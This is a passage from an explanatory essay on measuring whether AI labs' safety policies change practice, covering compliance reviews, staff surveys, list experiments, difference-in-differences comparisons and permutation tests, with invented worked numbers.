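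The value of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at published documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, the accountants work with technical experts, read internal reports, interview staff and examine the company's code and monitoring systems. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. After either version, the company could accurately say that an independent third party had reviewed its compliance.

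The reviewer also has to turn general wording into something checkable. For a promise to maintain filters against weapons requests, the reviewer could list every product that gives access to the model and check that the filter is on in each. This could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but only if the list included tools that customers never see.

Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This is good for safety, but it makes the effect of a policy harder to measure because staff may follow the rules more closely in the weeks before a review than during the rest of the year. Reviewers can reduce the problem by examining randomly chosen dates from the whole year.

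Staff might also censor themselves in interviews, though some may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. A review that misses a problem can falsely reassure people. Reviewers are also a security risk, since they may learn how the company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

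Anthropic does not promise in its policy to publish the results of its roughly annual compliance reviews. The policy bars outside reviewers of the company's risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but it does not apply these conditions to compliance reviewers. A firm that hoped to be hired for the next year's compliance review would have a reason to be lenient, and Anthropic could reduce that concern by applying the same conditions to both kinds of review.

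The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. GovAI calls the standard for "highly capable" a very high bar.

A compliance review could also provide some evidence of a policy's effect with little extra work. For each requirement, the reviewer would record whether the company had the practice before it wrote the rule, and whether anyone has since proposed dropping it. A requirement that described an existing practice, and that nobody has proposed dropping, has probably changed very little.

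### Asking the people who do the work

Records don't show whether staff expect their managers to support them when a safety problem threatens a launch. Industrial safety researchers have studied this for decades with safety-climate surveys, which ask employees how their organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. For an AI lab, the most useful questions would be about specific events, such as whether anyone postponed work because of a test result during the last launch, rather than whether the company cares about safety.

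An outside organization would have to hold the survey answers, publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and repeat the same questions for several years. It would also need answers from most of the staff, unlike the existing surveys on reporting channels, which relied on volunteers. Managers could still influence the result by encouraging good answers or scheduling the survey just after a successful launch, and they would have a strong reason to do so if their bonuses depended on the score. The researchers should therefore compare the answers with launch records from the same months.

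Researchers could measure any effect more directly by repeating the ACM vignette experiment with lab staff, using a realistic launch decision instead of a general dilemma. Half the participants would see an ambiguous test result alongside the relevant clause of the company's policy, and the other half would see only the result. They could also vary whether the company had announced a release date, to test whether the clause still affected decisions under deadline pressure.

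On a question that divides staff evenly, such an experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points. Few labs have that many people who take part in release decisions. Staff would also know which answer the company wanted.

An unannounced drill would come closer to real behaviour. Security teams already send their colleagues fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A lab could insert a worrying but false test result into its usual system, then record who reported it and how quickly. Half of the drills would use a result that crosses a written threshold, and the rest would use an equally worrying result in an area that no threshold covers. If staff reported the first kind much more often, the written threshold would be the likely reason. Managers could spoil the drill by warning their teams, and too many drills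 might lead someone to dismiss a real alarm.

Few people would tell their employer that they had skipped a required safety check, even in a survey that promised anonymity. In a list experiment, respondents don't have to say which things they have done. Researchers randomly divide the staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and the other sees the same four plus "I skipped a required safety check". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true.

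Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average count is 1.9 in the group with four statements and 2.2 in the group with five. The groups are otherwise alike, so the extra statement accounts for the difference:

2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3

Each person who skipped a check adds one to their own count, so an average increase of 0.3 implies that 30% of staff skipped one, without revealing which people did.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the 95% confidence interval with 100 people in each group runs from about 2% to 58%. With 1,000 in each group, it narrows to about 21% to 39%. A direct question put to just 200 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if they answered honestly. A list experiment is worth the loss of precision only if many people would lie when asked directly.

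The method also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't affect how people count the other four, and that they answer truthfully. Answering "five" would reveal that the fifth statement is true of that person, so the harmless statements should include some that are rarely true. A company that wanted a good result could ask about a check that hardly anyone is responsible for. The estimated percentage of all staff who skip it would then be low, even if those few skipped it constantly.

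### Comparing practice before and after a policy changes

Researchers can also study whether engineers' work changes when a policy does. Anthropic keeps dated versions of its policy online, and it had issued nine by July 2026. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. Researchers could use its test logs to check how often it tested before and after the change. If it kept testing every three months, the old rule had probably made little difference to the schedule. If it began testing half as often, the old rule had probably been making it test more often than it otherwise would have.

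Other things, such as laws and the models, may change at the same time as a company's safety policy. A difference-in-differences comparison tries to remove their influence by measuring how much more or less engineers' work changed at that company than at companies that kept their policy the same over the same period.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company adopts a policy and its average testing time rises from 10 days per model to 16. At similar companies that adopted nothing, testing rises from 10 days to 13. The estimated effect is the adopter's increase minus the increase elsewhere:

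(16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3 days

A researcher who looked only at the adopter might credit the policy with all six extra days. The comparison with other companies assumes that, without the policy, the adopter's testing would have grown by the same three days as testing elsewhere, to 13 days, and this could be false in many ways.

| Possible problem | Example | Likely error in the 3-day estimate |
|---|---|---|
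| Different trends | The adopter was already expanding its tests faster than the others | Too high |
| Reason for adopting | The adopter's next model looked more dangerous and needed longer tests anyway | Too high |
| Another event | The adopter had a security breach in the same months | Too high |
| Better records | The adopter began counting test days it had previously ignored | Too high |
| Copying | Other companies tested for longer because the adopter's policy raised expectations | Too low |
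| Early start | The adopter lengthened its tests before the policy took effect | Too low |
| Automation | The adopter automated its tests and now does more in each day | Too low |

Copying is a serious concern in this industry, and Anthropic counts its rivals' similar frameworks as a success of its own policy. If one of the three extra days at the other companies came from copying the adopter, the policy's true effect on the adopter was four days, and the comparison missed its effect on the other companies. In a study of OpenAI's changes in summer 2026, the Hugging Face breach would be the other event.

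Researchers would need several years of consistent records from each company to check whether testing had followed similar trends before the policy. They would also have to agree on the measure in advance. A company that knew researchers were counting days of testing could keep a test running over a weekend when little work was done. Hours of expert work would be a better measure, although companies could inflate those too.

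A company could provide another estimate by asking its staff for predictions. Before a new rule takes effect, the people who run the tests would write down how they would handle the next model without it and leave their answers with an outside organization. Staff who liked the rule might understate what they would have done anyway, but they would make their predictions before anyone knew how the launch had gone, whereas people offer recollections once they have a reason to defend or criticize the policy.

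### The problem of having so few companies

Even with perfect records, researchers would have very few companies to compare. METR counted twelve with published frameworks in December 2025. Suppose researchers have reliable data on all twelve. One company changes its policy, and its testing time then rises more than at any of the other eleven.

A permutation test calculates how likely this result would be by chance. If the policy change had no effect, and each of the twelve companies was equally likely to have the largest increase, the company that changed its policy would come first one time in twelve. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this striking if the policy did nothing, is therefore 1/12, or about 8%. That is above the 5% threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

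The p-value cannot be lower than 1/12, because ranking first is the most extreme outcome possible. It would be 1/12 whether the company added three days of testing or 300. With only one company changing its policy, researchers would need at least 20 companies to reach 5%, and there may not be 20 that develop frontier models.

Data on more launches would make each company's average more reliable, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Ten launches at one company share the same managers, budget and policy, so they aren't ten independent tests of the policy. It would help more if a second company made a similar change. There are 66 ways to choose two companies from twelve, so if the two that changed had the two largest increases, the p-value would be 1/66, or about 1.5%. This still assumes that any two companies were equally likely to have the largest increases, which would be false if both had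 changed their policies because they were about to release unusually dangerous models.

Running the comparison inside one company may work better. An AI lab could introduce a new rule to its teams in a random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. If a lab had eight similar teams and chose four at random to start first, there would be 70 ways to choose them. If those four then showed the four largest improvements, the p-value would be 1/70, or about 1.4%.

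In a trial that introduced a rule to some teams before others, the teams would have to be separate enough that those still waiting didn't copy the rest. The trial couldn't measure the effect of having a safety policy rather than none, since every team would already work at a company that had one. And no lab should withhold a filter against biological weapons from half of its products to test the filter's effect. But many rules are about procedure, such as when a review has to start or who must sign off on a test plan. Companies usually introduce these rules without knowing whether they help, and teams that waited a few months for one would lose little.
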